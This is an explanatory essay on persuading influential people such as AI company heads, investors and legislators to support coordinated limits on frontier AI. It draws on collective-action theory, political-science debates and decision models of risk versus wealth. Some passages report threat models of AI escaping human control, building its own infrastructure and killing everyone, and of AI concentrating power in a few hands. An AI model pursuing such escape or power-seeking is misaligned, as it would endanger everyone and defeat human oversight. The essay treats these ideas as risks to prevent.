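# Persuading influential people to support coordinated limits on a dangerous technology

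## Influential people and the coordination problem they face

Some technologies endanger people far beyond those who build, buy or use them. Nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and fossil fuels are older examples, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest. A fairly small number of people have a lot of influence over whether such a technology goes ahead. Many of them profit from it, and some also fear it. One way to reduce the danger is to persuade these people to press for limits that would bind everyone, including themselves and their competitors. This is difficult because a person can sincerely want everyone to stop and still have good reasons to continue, a problem economists have studied since the 1960s.

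### Who counts as influential

Influential people, or elites, are people whose wealth, office, expertise or contacts give them far more effect on policy than ordinary citizens have. This definition deliberately includes people who aren't rich, such as a religious leader with no fortune or a badly paid official who drafts the rules. The political scientists Gilens and Page note in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) that some theories of elite power focus on money, while others focus on social status or on who holds the top posts in companies, parties, government and the military.

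These people have different kinds of power. The head of a company can delay a product, move staff off a project, or tell a competitor directly what terms would be acceptable. Investors can refuse to provide the next round of money and, with enough shares, replace the board. Other wealthy people with no stake in the industry can fund research institutes, campaigns and lobbyists for years. Legislators write bills and can summon a company head to answer questions in public. Heads of government can bargain with each other, which a treaty requires. Religious and cultural figures have audiences who trust them about right and wrong, including many people who would ignore a scientist.

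An ordinary citizen can vote, donate a little, write letters and march, and then has to hope that many others do the same.

### Why rivals who agree on the danger still carry on

Restraint means slowing, capping or stopping the development of a technology because of its dangers. The economist Mancur Olson explained why restraint might not happen even if everyone described in the last few paragraphs favoured it.

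*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) disputes the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it together. If a group obtains a common good, every member enjoys it, including those who did nothing to help. Helping takes effort or resources, and in a large group one member's help barely changes the result. A rational, self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others, who reason the same way, and the group never obtains the good. Olson held that this is true even when the members agree unanimously about the goal and how to reach it. A campaign could therefore convince every rival of a technology's danger without changing their incentive to carry on with it.

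In the encyclopedia entry *Collective Action* (2008), Olson considers firms that would all profit if their industry produced less and prices rose. Any firm still in the market gets the higher price, whether or not it cut its own output. Limiting a dangerous technology poses much the same problem, with safety in place of the higher price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls these "constraint cases", in which contributing means holding back, as with limits on pollution. Free-riding on limits to a dangerous technology means enjoying the safety that others' restraint provides without holding back oneself.

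To illustrate the trap with invented numbers, suppose there are five rival companies. Each one that holds back loses 10 in profit and makes the world safer by an amount worth 4 to each of the five.

| What the others do | This company holds back | This company carries on |
|---|---|---|
| All four hold back | 20 − 10 = 10 | 16 |
| None hold back | 4 − 10 = −6 | 0 |

Each of the five is 6 better off carrying on than holding back, whatever the others do. So all five carry on and end up with 0, though each would have preferred the 10 they would get if all held back. Game theorists call this a many-party prisoner's dilemma. Real cases are less tidy, since much of what a company loses by stopping alone is ground lost to its rivals, and it would lose far less ground if they stopped too.

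The two left-hand results in the table, −6 and 10, correspond to two different requests. Unilateral restraint is restraint by one actor while its rivals carry on. A coordinated limit is restraint that the main rivals accept together, by agreement, law or treaty. A company head can refuse unilateral restraint and want a coordinated limit without hypocrisy. But one who never intends to stop can say the same thing, and a listener will struggle to tell the difference until someone proposes an actual limit.

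People often call this a coordination problem, which is fine in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term more narrowly, for cases where people want compatible things and fail only for lack of information, as when two friends trying to meet go to different cathedrals. If rivals developing a dangerous technology were in that position, one frank meeting might be enough. Where their interests conflict, each also needs some assurance that the others will not cheat. The situation is also not quite a game of chicken, in which either driver can prevent the crash by swerving, because a company that stops while its rivals carry on removes only its own share of the danger.

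Olson made an exception for small groups, and the case for approaching elites rests largely on it. In a small group, each member's choice visibly affects the others, so they have a reason to bargain. Each member also gets a larger share of the benefit from what it does for the group, such as half in an industry of two equal firms compared with a tenth in an industry of ten. Even small groups usually do less than would be best for all their members, and the member with the most at stake tends to carry an unfair share of the burden, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Large groups need either coercion or what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards and penalties that depend on whether a person contributed.

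Influential people can help because the heads of a few leading companies are a small enough group to bargain with one another, and legislators and heads of government can compel compliance. But opponents also benefit from being few. A handful of firms that would lose money from a limit can organise against it far more easily than the millions of people it would protect, each of whom has only a tiny stake in the effort and a strong incentive to leave it to others.

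As of December 2026, this coordination problem is a practical one in AI. A few companies build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and compete for the same customers, staff and investors. Company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026, but development has continued, and no agreement binds the main rivals to slow down together.

### From private belief to a limit that holds

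For this strategy to work, an influential person who is privately persuaded must take a public stand, the stand must put pressure on governments or rivals, the pressure must lead to a coordinated limit, and those it covers must comply.

Each link can fail on its own. A person may agree that the danger is serious but conclude that dealing with it is somebody else's job. People who believe in the danger may keep quiet because each is waiting for others to speak first, a pattern that researchers study with threshold models and the idea of common knowledge. A public stand, meaning a named and checkable statement or act in support of restraint, can make headlines without moving anyone who has the power to decide. Governments under pressure can still fail to agree on terms, or can agree on terms that leave out an important rival. Parties to a limit can also sign it and cheat, so their willingness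 to sign depends heavily on verification, the means by which each party checks on the others.

Because the probabilities multiply, the whole chain is less likely to hold than intuition suggests. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chain has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Success at one link is also weak evidence about the next. A campaigner who has privately convinced twenty executives has learned very little about the prospects for a treaty.

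### Do elites really shape policy?

The chain rests on the assumption that influential people's views move policy more than other people's views do. The best-known test of that assumption has turned out to be surprisingly fragile, even though the assumption sounds obvious.

Gilens and Page studied 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens estimated support among people at the 50th income percentile, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent economic elites. They measured interest groups' preferences with a separate index, based on how many powerful groups were for and against the change. They then tested which of the three sets of preferences best predicted whether the change took effect within four years.

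Considered separately, support among average citizens, affluent people and interest groups each went with policy change. When all three were considered together, the coefficient for average citizens, which measures how strongly their support went with a policy change, fell from 0.64 to 0.03. The coefficient for the affluent fell only from 0.81 to 0.76, and the one for interest groups from 0.59 to 0.56. In the model's predictions, support among average citizens made almost no difference to a proposal's chance of passing, while that chance rose from 18 percent when one in five affluent people favoured the proposal to 45 percent when four in five did.

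Gilens and Page wrote that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", and critics challenged that claim. Journalists summed up the study as proof that America is an oligarchy, a conclusion Gilens and Page did not draw.

The first difficulty is that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), re-examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6 percent of them. Of the 185 disagreements, the rich won 98 and the middle class won 87, a 53 to 47 percent split that could easily be due to chance. The rich did somewhat better at getting new policies passed. Proposals that only the rich favoured passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for those only the middle class favoured.

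When two groups agree this often, a regression has difficulty separating their influence on policy. Bashir (2015) simulated data in which average citizens had a real influence of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over a fifth of the trials, the Gilens and Page method still estimated the citizens' influence as essentially zero. Bashir also stressed that Gilens and Page's full model explains only 7.4 percent of the variation in policy outcomes, a figure they had reported themselves. Gilens and Page thought crude measures of elite and interest-group views might be part of the reason. Even if they are right, it is hard to conclude from such a model that anyone "dominates" policy.

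The newest critique, Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), concerns a method from Gilens's earlier work that many later studies copied. To get around the overlap in opinion, Gilens had kept only the policies on which support among two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns split those policies into the ones the affluent liked more than the poor did and the ones they liked less. Within each set, policies with more support among the poor were more likely to pass. But the policies the affluent liked more passed more often overall and tended to have less support among the poor. Combining the two sets therefore made the relationship between poor people's support and passage disappear, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Enns then simulated a thousand datasets in which rich and poor had exactly equal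 influence, and the method still showed strong influence for the rich and none for the poor.

The same doubt applies to the best evidence from outside the United States. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, 2023) found that policy tilted towards high earners in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. In the simplest comparison, middle-income support predicted policy change about half as strongly as high-income support did. But to separate the groups properly, the study relied on preference-gap methods that Enns rejects.

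So the claim that ordinary people have no influence looks wrong, or at least unproven, but elites may still have more. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman argued to Enns that most people take "politicians listen to rich people" as a relative statement, and that influence surely rises a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top. Enns agreed about the top, and both accepted that these survey data cannot show it. They disagreed about how much the political conclusions need to change.

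For anyone planning to persuade elites, the lack of data on people at the very top matters more than the statistical faults. The "affluent" person in the Gilens and Page data had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns points out that a household of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, would reach the 90th percentile, and that some political networks of the super-rich expect yearly donations larger than that household's income. Gilens and Page argued that the truly wealthy hold similar views to the affluent and probably have more influence, which is plausible, but they did not measure this directly. They also had no data on officials or party activists, and they measured what people told pollsters, which is very different from a company head telephoning a senator.

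Two findings hold up fairly well in this debate. The first is that organised interest groups matter. When Enns treated the public as a single body, public opinion and interest groups predicted policy about equally strongly. Supporters of a limit therefore have reason to seek backing from both elites and the public, and to expect opposition from an organised industry. The second is that blocking a policy is much easier than passing one, and a new limit on a technology has to be passed. Bashir counted outcomes in the same cases, without using regression, and found that proposals favoured by at least 80 percent of affluent Americans became policy only 52 percent of the time.

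## Calculating what restraint is worth to a self-interested person

Passing a limit takes sustained effort, and some of the people best placed to help would lose money if it passed. An appeal to conscience might persuade them, but a campaigner can't count on it. So it is useful to work out whether a coordinated limit would benefit someone who cares only about staying alive and rich. Often it would, though a lot depends on the person's age and how much of their fortune is invested in the technology.

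### A worked example

A hypothetical investor has 10 units of wealth, 1 of which is in AI shares. The race between AI companies has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the world survives, the shares double in value. The investor could sell their shares alone, which would lower the risk to 9.9% and leave their wealth at 10. Or the main rivals could all accept a limit, which would cut the risk to 3% but halve the value of the shares.

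Choosing between these means weighing money against survival. Economists often assume that equal proportional gains in wealth are worth the same, so that going from 10 to 20 is as good as going from 20 to 40. The natural logarithm (ln) has this property. Let V be the value of staying alive at today's wealth, on a scale where multiplying wealth by 2.718 is worth 1 and death counts as zero. Then:

expected utility = chance of survival × (V + ln(wealth ÷ 10))

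| What happens | Chance of survival | Wealth if alive | Expected utility | If V = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, investor keeps the shares | 0.900 | 11 | 0.900 × (V + 0.095) | 4.586 |
| Investor sells out alone | 0.901 | 10 | 0.901 × V | 4.505 |
| Coordinated limit | 0.970 | 9.5 | 0.970 × (V − 0.051) | 4.800 |

The limit is better than racing if 0.07 × V is more than 0.136, that is, if V is above about 1.9. Selling out alone is better than racing only if 0.001 × V is more than 0.086, which requires V to be above about 86.

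V is easier to grasp as the risk of death the investor would accept to double their fortune. At a V of 1.9 they would accept up to 26%, which is reckless. At 5 they would accept 12%, and at 86 only 0.8%. Every investor with a V between 1.9 and 86 has selfish reasons both to want the limit and to keep their shares until it arrives.

Some billionaires would surely refuse even a 0.8% risk of death to double a fortune they can't spend anyway, and on these numbers they should sell. But the example overstates what selling achieves, because somebody else buys the shares and the company carries on much as before. If one investor's exit lowered the risk by 0.001 percentage points instead of 0.1, selling would make sense only if V were above about 8,600.

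### How much the inputs matter

All of these inputs are illustrative. The 10% is at least within the range that people in the field discuss. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. The 3% is much less certain, because nobody has measured how much a limit would improve safety.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a good deal:

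| Change to the example | The limit beats racing if V is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| Half of the investor's wealth is in AI shares | 9.2 |
| All of it is in AI shares | 18.5 |
| AI shares rise tenfold under racing | 9.0 |
| The limit cuts the risk only to 9% | 13.2 |
| Racing carries a 1% risk and the limit 0.3% | 20.8 |

With V at 5, the investor stops favouring the limit once AI shares exceed about 26% of their wealth, so a diversified billionaire is much easier to persuade than a founder whose wealth is all in one AI company. An investor who would gladly give up half the value of their shares for a limit that works has little reason to give up the same amount for one that barely reduces the danger. That is an argument for describing a specific, enforceable limit to such people, since a general plea for caution leaves them to guess how much the danger would fall.

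The assumption that shares would halve may be too pessimistic. Limits sometimes protect the companies already in a market, and DuPont stood to profit from a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals once it had substitutes to sell.

### What a life is worth in money

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) provides a realistic way to estimate V. When US government agencies set safety rules, they value an average American life at around $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. For someone with 40 years left, that is about 4.5 times everything they will consume in that time. If wealth includes future earnings, V is therefore about 4.5, close to the 5 in the example. Nobody has comparable estimates for billionaires.

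At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Jones assumes that AI will go ahead and asks how much people should spend on making it less likely to cause extinction. In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption now and spending on safety. Extinction, if it comes, comes once, at the end of the period, and more spending makes it less likely. The person cares nothing for future generations. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, the best choice satisfies:

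s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everybody spends 1% more on safety. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. With a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. So even with cautious inputs, a selfish population should spend nearly 2% of its income on safety.

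The fuller model gives higher numbers. Its baseline is a 1% extinction risk after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. Jones also drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2%, and the best spending level averaged above 8% of GDP. Spending nothing made sense mainly when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

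The effectiveness figures are guesses, as Jones more or less acknowledges by varying them so widely. A more important limitation here is that everyone in the model spends together, so nobody can free-ride. Jones's numbers therefore support a policy that applies to everybody, but they give a selfish individual very little reason to contribute their own money.

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), considers whether to develop the technology at all. Suppose that in each year AI runs, the economy and consumption grow by 10%, but there is a 1% risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). Jones starts with a ratio of 6. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

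How long society should run AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With the logarithmic utility of the worked example, society should run AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows about 55-fold and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Many economists think extra money loses its value faster than that. If the parameter that controls this is 2, rather than 1 as in the logarithmic case, society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a cumulative risk of about 4%.

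The two answers differ so much because in the second case even infinite wealth is worth only a finite amount. With a V of 5, such an investor would not accept a risk of death above one in six for any sum of money. People who are already very rich are probably closer to this case than to the logarithmic one, so they are more likely to support a limit than the worked example suggests.

There is an exception if AI could also cure diseases and slow ageing. The earlier paper finds that people should then accept relatively large risks, a result Jones describes as surprising. A rich person soon has enough money, but more years of life are valuable for the same reason that avoiding extinction is. If AI doubled the remaining life of someone who cared only about the number of years, they would break even at a 50% risk of death.

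### The cost of delay to the old and the ill

Even a small loss from delaying the technology's benefits can undo the case for a limit. The investor with a V of 5 preferred the limit, which gave an expected utility of 4.800, against 4.586 for racing. Suppose that racing would bring treatments for ageing, and that a limit would delay them enough to make the investor's remaining life worth 5% less. Under the limit, V falls to 4.75 and expected utility to 4.558, so the investor prefers racing. The preference switches at a loss of about 4.4%.

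Caring more about survival hardly increases the loss an investor would accept for the limit. Even an investor with no interest in money would stop supporting it at a loss of about 7.2% of their remaining life, because that loss cancels out the benefit of raising the chance of survival from 90% to 97%.

The length of delay that would make racing the better choice for the investor depends heavily on age and health. Assume, in racing's favor, that it would deliver working treatments at once and that nearly all the value of the investor's life lies in the years those treatments would add. Each year of delay then adds a risk of missing the treatments roughly equal to the investor's chance of dying that year. Someone with a 0.2% annual chance of death, typical of a fairly young adult, could accept a delay of about 22 years before racing looked better. At 1% a year, which most people reach at around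 60, the figure is about four and a half years. At 10% a year, typical of great age or serious illness, it is five months. If racing has only an even chance of producing the treatments, these periods roughly double.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for haste on these grounds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive, who will all otherwise die of something, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

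The simplest version of the argument compares life expectancies. An average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence went well and gave everyone the health and low annual risk of death of a young adult, that person could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

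Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable. That figure comes from the simple model, and the later ones add progress in safety research, a preference for having good things sooner, and the fact that a person's thousandth year is probably worth less to them than their fiftieth. These additions matter a lot. For example, someone who discounts future years by 3% a year values 1,400 more years of life only about 43% more than 40 more years, so the highest risk they should accept falls from 97% to 30%. If they have only 10 years left, the highest acceptable risk is 74%. Discounting therefore greatly weakens the argument for a healthy 40-year-old, but weakens it much less for someone near death.

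Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AI that matches human abilities and then pause briefly before full deployment. So someone convinced by Bostrom might still back a coordinated limit if it was short and came late. The question to discuss with them is probably whether AI already matches human abilities. By this reasoning, waiting one more year is worthwhile if the year's safety work lowers the risk of extinction by more than the person's own chance of dying during that year.

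Critics have mostly attacked the decision to consider only people now alive. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that it omits other important factors. One commenter expected people to quote its narrow calculation as a vague general argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse considering only existing people, all things considered, but that this stance might be one component of a more plausible view.

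The criticism is fair if the question is what humanity should do. It is less useful with a selfish listener, who cares about their own life and not about future generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors should accept more. A selfish 80-year-old has only a few years of life to lose, while humanity could lose its whole future.

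Few people are quite that selfish, and many 80-year-olds have grandchildren to think about. At 58, Olle Häggström is within the age range where Bostrom's argument starts to apply, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerating towards superintelligence under present circumstances "abhorrent". He also worries that AI could kill him before he is 65. The hope of a longer life gives people a reason to hurry only if they expect to survive the attempt, so even a self-interested person's choice depends heavily on how great they believe the risk is.

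A campaigner should expect an older person to object that a limit would delay medicine, even if they don't say so. One answer is to design the limit to delay medicine as little as possible, for instance by restricting the training of more powerful models while letting researchers use existing ones for drug discovery.

### Losing one's position

An influential person could survive the arrival of superintelligence but lose nearly everything that makes them influential. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI could leave a small group in effective control of the most important political and economic decisions. Today, anyone who wants to run a huge company or stage a coup needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. If AI can do the work, those people lose that leverage. Hadshar expects that elections and courts might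 formally continue but no longer matter much.

Most of today's elites would lose from this. A bank chairman, a general, a senator and the head of the fourth-best AI company all have power because other people need what they control. Hadshar agrees that some current elites, and people at AI companies that aren't in the lead, would lose out along with the public.

Suppose that racing creates some chance that a few people take control and the investor ends up with a tenth of their present wealth, and that a limit would prevent this. If that chance is above about 6%, the limit is better for the investor on financial grounds alone, even if nobody is going to die.

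This motive is strong but unreliable. It works on people who expect to lose, but the heads of the leading companies may well expect to win, and some investors may too. Hadshar thinks AI will make it much easier to turn money into work, because anyone with enough money and computing power can easily make more copies of an AI worker. A billionaire might reasonably welcome that, but it would be good news only if whoever controlled the best systems kept selling access to them and respecting other people's property. In the situation Hadshar describes, it isn't obvious what would make them do so.

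Fear of losing power can also drive people to race. An official who fears that a rival country will control superintelligence may conclude that their own country has to get there first. That fear is a reason to support a limit only if the limit covers the rival. A limit could also concentrate power in the government that enforces it. Hadshar notes that government oversight of AI companies might prevent a coup by a company but make abuse by officials easier.

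The likely losers also won't necessarily act together. Hadshar argues that the leading companies could buy off potential opponents with favourable deals, and that the change could come gradually, with AI disrupting people's ability to make sense of events so much that they fail to notice it. Hadshar has also heard the suggestion that everyone will see how terrible the outcome would be and start being sensible, but is "not betting on it" because it hasn't happened before.

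### Hoping to escape

Some rich people might believe that a remote estate, a bunker or enough money would protect them from the harm. This belief weakens the self-interested case for a limit even if it is false, because people act on the risk they think they face.

Suppose the investor with a V of 5 thinks a shelter would save them in half of the disasters that kill everyone else. Their risk under racing falls from 10% to 5%, and under the limit from 3% to 1.5%. They still prefer the limit, but only slightly. If they think the shelter would work at least 60% of the time, they prefer racing.

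Whether a shelter could work that well depends on the disaster. A well-stocked refuge might get somebody through an engineered pandemic if it admitted nobody who was infected. It probably would not help against an AI that builds its own infrastructure, improves itself and no longer needs humans, an outcome that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn described in a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold. Tallinn compared humans' position to that of species humans have driven extinct. Such an AI would have no particular reason to spare the places where rich people live.

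The calculation also overstates the shelter's value, because it assumes that the survivor keeps the same life and fortune. Wealth is mostly a claim on other people's work. Shares in companies whose staff and customers are dead are worth nothing, and a private security team has little reason to keep taking orders from someone who can no longer pay it. If life after a disaster is worth half as much to the owner as life before it, a shelter that always works is worth only as much as one that works half the time and gives them their old life back. The hope of relying on a shelter is therefore hard to justify, but a campaigner may have to ask about it directly, since people tend not to mention it.

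### Jaan Tallinn's stake and his call for a halt

Jaan Tallinn is a useful test case because he is a major early investor in Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, but wants AI training to stop. In early December 2026, he told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if AI does not stay under human control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He argues that AI is now helping to build more AI, which makes its capabilities grow exponentially. "That process needs to stop," he said. People could keep using existing models during the moratorium while they prepared for more careful next steps (Dina, 2026; Daily Baltic, 2026, *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction*).

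He spoke about two weeks after the company's shares began trading. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* that the shares went on sale at $83, ended the first day at around $97 and were down to $85 the following afternoon. Each of the seven co-founders owned roughly 240 million shares, so that fall cut each founder's paper wealth by nearly $3 billion. Anyone with a large holding has a lot to lose from a moratorium that investors take seriously.

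Selfishness alone could still explain what Tallinn wants. In the hardest version of the worked example, all of a person's wealth is in AI shares that double under racing and halve under a limit. At a 10% risk of death under racing, that person should want the limit if V is above 18.5, which is true of anyone who would refuse a 3.6% risk of death to double their fortune. Tallinn sounds much more worried than a 10% risk would suggest. If racing carried a 50% risk and a limit cut it to 15%, a V of 2.7 would be enough. The same person, like a company head who won't stop alone, would have no selfish reason to sell their shares first.

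Tallinn also pointed to the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction. Investors rarely praise a government for keeping their own company's product off the market, and it seems unlikely that he did so to protect Anthropic's lead. This weakens the cynical explanation for his support of a halt to training. On that explanation, a halt that leaves existing models on sale might suit a company that already has some of the best ones, and could save it a fortune in training costs. Dina notes that some people similarly dismiss the industry's calls for regulation as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead.

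Tallinn was worried about AI long before he had an Anthropic fortune to protect. He helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed, and signed the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months. His example is good evidence that a large stake doesn't stop a person who already believes in the danger from asking for a limit, but much weaker evidence that anyone could persuade an unworried shareholder to share his view.

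## Deciding whom to approach

A campaigner has time for a limited number of meetings, and the people with the most power over a technology are often the hardest to persuade. Choosing well means weighing how much each person could do against how likely they are to help.

### Four questions about each candidate

It helps to write down the decision that has to change, such as a vote on a bill or a company's offer to stop if its rivals do. The campaigner can then ask the same questions about everyone on the list:

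1. Can this person move that decision, directly or through someone they know?
2. Is their power owned or borrowed?
3. What would they lose by supporting a limit?
4. Whom do their peers listen to?

The writer Samo Burja distinguishes owned power, which a person keeps after changing course, from borrowed power, which investors, boards, voters or superiors can withdraw. A quick way to apply the distinction is to ask what power someone would still have after announcing support for a limit. A billionaire would still have their money, but the board might remove a company head.

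It isn't always obvious whose support a powerful person depends on. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board's authority over Altman turned out to depend on the employees.

Losses go beyond money. A billionaire with no AI shares may still own a business that needs the government's goodwill. The Yale School of Management surveyed 70 executives in September 2025, and Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) described business leaders who criticised White House policies in private but kept fairly quiet in public for fear of retribution.

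The order of the meetings depends mostly on which peers influence each person. If a company head takes more notice of a former colleague than of any campaigner, the meeting with the colleague comes first.

A low chance of success is not enough reason to rule someone out. A company head with a 1-in-50 chance of acting is a better use of a meeting than a legislator with a 1-in-5 chance if the company head's help would make more than ten times as much difference, as it sometimes would.

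### Comparing five kinds of candidate

The answers below are rough judgements about typical cases. A backbench legislator holds no post in the government or the party leadership.

| Candidate | Decisions they can move | Owned or borrowed power | What they would lose | Whom their peers listen to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | The company's own pace, and talks with rivals | Mostly borrowed, from investors, the board and staff | Perhaps the job, and much of a fortune tied to the company | Other company heads, senior researchers |
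| Investor with AI holdings | Future funding, sometimes a board vote | Owned if the money is theirs, borrowed if they manage it for clients | Depends on how much of their wealth is in AI | Co-investors, founders they have backed |
| Billionaire without AI holdings | Few directly, but can pay for campaigns and make introductions | Mostly owned | Little money, perhaps some friendships or official favour | Other wealthy people, trusted advisers |
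| Backbench legislator | Can propose a bill or question a minister, but rarely decides the result | Borrowed, from voters and the party | Little, unless the party or district depends on the industry | Party leaders, committee colleagues |
| Religious leader or celebrity | Almost none directly, but can change what an audience cares about | A celebrity's is borrowed from the audience, a religious leader's often from superiors too | Some credibility if the warning looks foolish | Others in the same faith or profession |

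Billionaires without AI holdings and backbench legislators are usually good people to start with, because they can help without giving up much. The campaign group ControlAI has concentrated on legislators. But a campaigner may keep recruiting easy supporters and never reach anyone with the power to decide, so each early meeting should include a request for an introduction to someone harder to reach.

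Investors are more useful than their direct power suggests, because company heads rely on their backing. A large investor who privately tells a company head "I would back you if you agreed to a joint limit" removes one of that person's best reasons to refuse. Religious leaders and celebrities are worth approaching early only if the decision depends on public feeling. They are a low priority when the decision is about the details of a bill.

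### Could a few company heads arrange a pause?

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, doubts in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) that company heads are as stuck as people assume. She grants that it sounds plausible in the abstract that rivals can't agree to stop building more dangerous AI. But four of the people supposedly trapped in this race are Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all say that AI poses a huge risk. They are extremely rich and capable, and one is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Grace questions whether, if the four decided to pause together, they would really fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out the verification.

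One of those other people is China's leader, Xi Jinping. Grace asks whether the obstacle is that the company heads can't get his phone number, that he would refuse to talk, or that they have nothing he wants. She concludes that they are not "bringing their A game". Nearly all of this is questions, so it doesn't show that a pause is feasible, but it does challenge people who call a pause impossible to say which step would fail.

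Readers of *An easy coordination problem?* suggested several people to approach. One replied that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis depend on others for their power and may keep it only as long as their companies' AI keeps improving. Musk owns more of what he controls, but over time he too needs investors who expect growth, though not necessarily from AI. Xi probably depends on AI progress the least of the five.

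Borrowed power explains very well why none of the four stops alone, but it is a weaker explanation for why they don't propose stopping together. Investors who would sack a chief executive for handing the market to rivals have much less reason to sack one for saying "we will stop if they do", although a joint pause would probably still cost them money. Some of the people these leaders depend on for their power would also approve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a request from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* favoured slowing or stopping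 frontier development. A company head who needs to keep such people can point to their views to help justify proposing a joint limit.

The same reader argued that the industry has selected and conditioned its leaders for "maniacal dedication to progress", which makes it hard for them to notice when progress is against their interests. This is plausible, but all four have already publicly acknowledged the danger. The reader also suggested, more cynically, that they don't mean it, and that investors who hear "this could destroy the world" conclude that the product is powerful. The test, again, is whether they will discuss the terms of a specific joint limit. Altman and Amodei have since urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*), but a general appeal commits neither company to anything.

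Another reader blamed overconfidence, the bias that has led countries into wars each expected to win. The chances of winning a race can't add up to more than 100%, so if four company heads each put their own at 40%, some of them are wrong. *Letter to Heads of AI labs* (2025) tries to correct this with arithmetic. It estimates a 25% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2030 and, if that happens, a 30% chance of human extinction and a 40% chance that the winner becomes a permanent world dictator. A company head with a one-in-three chance of being that winner therefore has a 3.3% chance of ruling the world and a 7.5% chance of dying with everybody else. On these figures, only someone with more than a 75% chance of winning is more likely to rule the world than to die in the extinction.

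The writer calls the numbers "non-robust guesswork" and tells recipients to substitute their own. One reader made the stronger objection that quitting the race cuts a company head's chance of ruling the world to zero but doesn't obviously reduce the chance of extinction. The writer answered that someone who quit could work full-time persuading their contacts and the public, but admitted having no detailed plan. The letter's arithmetic is therefore a much better argument for a coordinated limit than for quitting alone.

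Some people might prefer to race even if they judged the odds accurately. The reader who raised overconfidence also imagined two companies that would each prefer a 49% chance of controlling everything, with a 2% chance of destroying the world, to a guaranteed half share. That gamble makes sense only for someone who values total control more than twice as much as half control, and such a person would have to be unusually power-hungry.

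The same reader described a more sympathetic motive. A company convinced that a rival's superintelligence would almost certainly be disastrous may press ahead with its own, even at a 50% risk of disaster. More evidence of danger won't persuade a company head who reasons like this. The limit has to bind the rival, as it does for officials who fear another country.

Grace's argument is weakest when it comes to Xi. The company heads can't give him the things he is most likely to want from the United States, such as access to advanced chips or changes in military policy. They could make an agreement between governments much easier by jointly saying they would accept it, but somebody would still have to persuade the governments.

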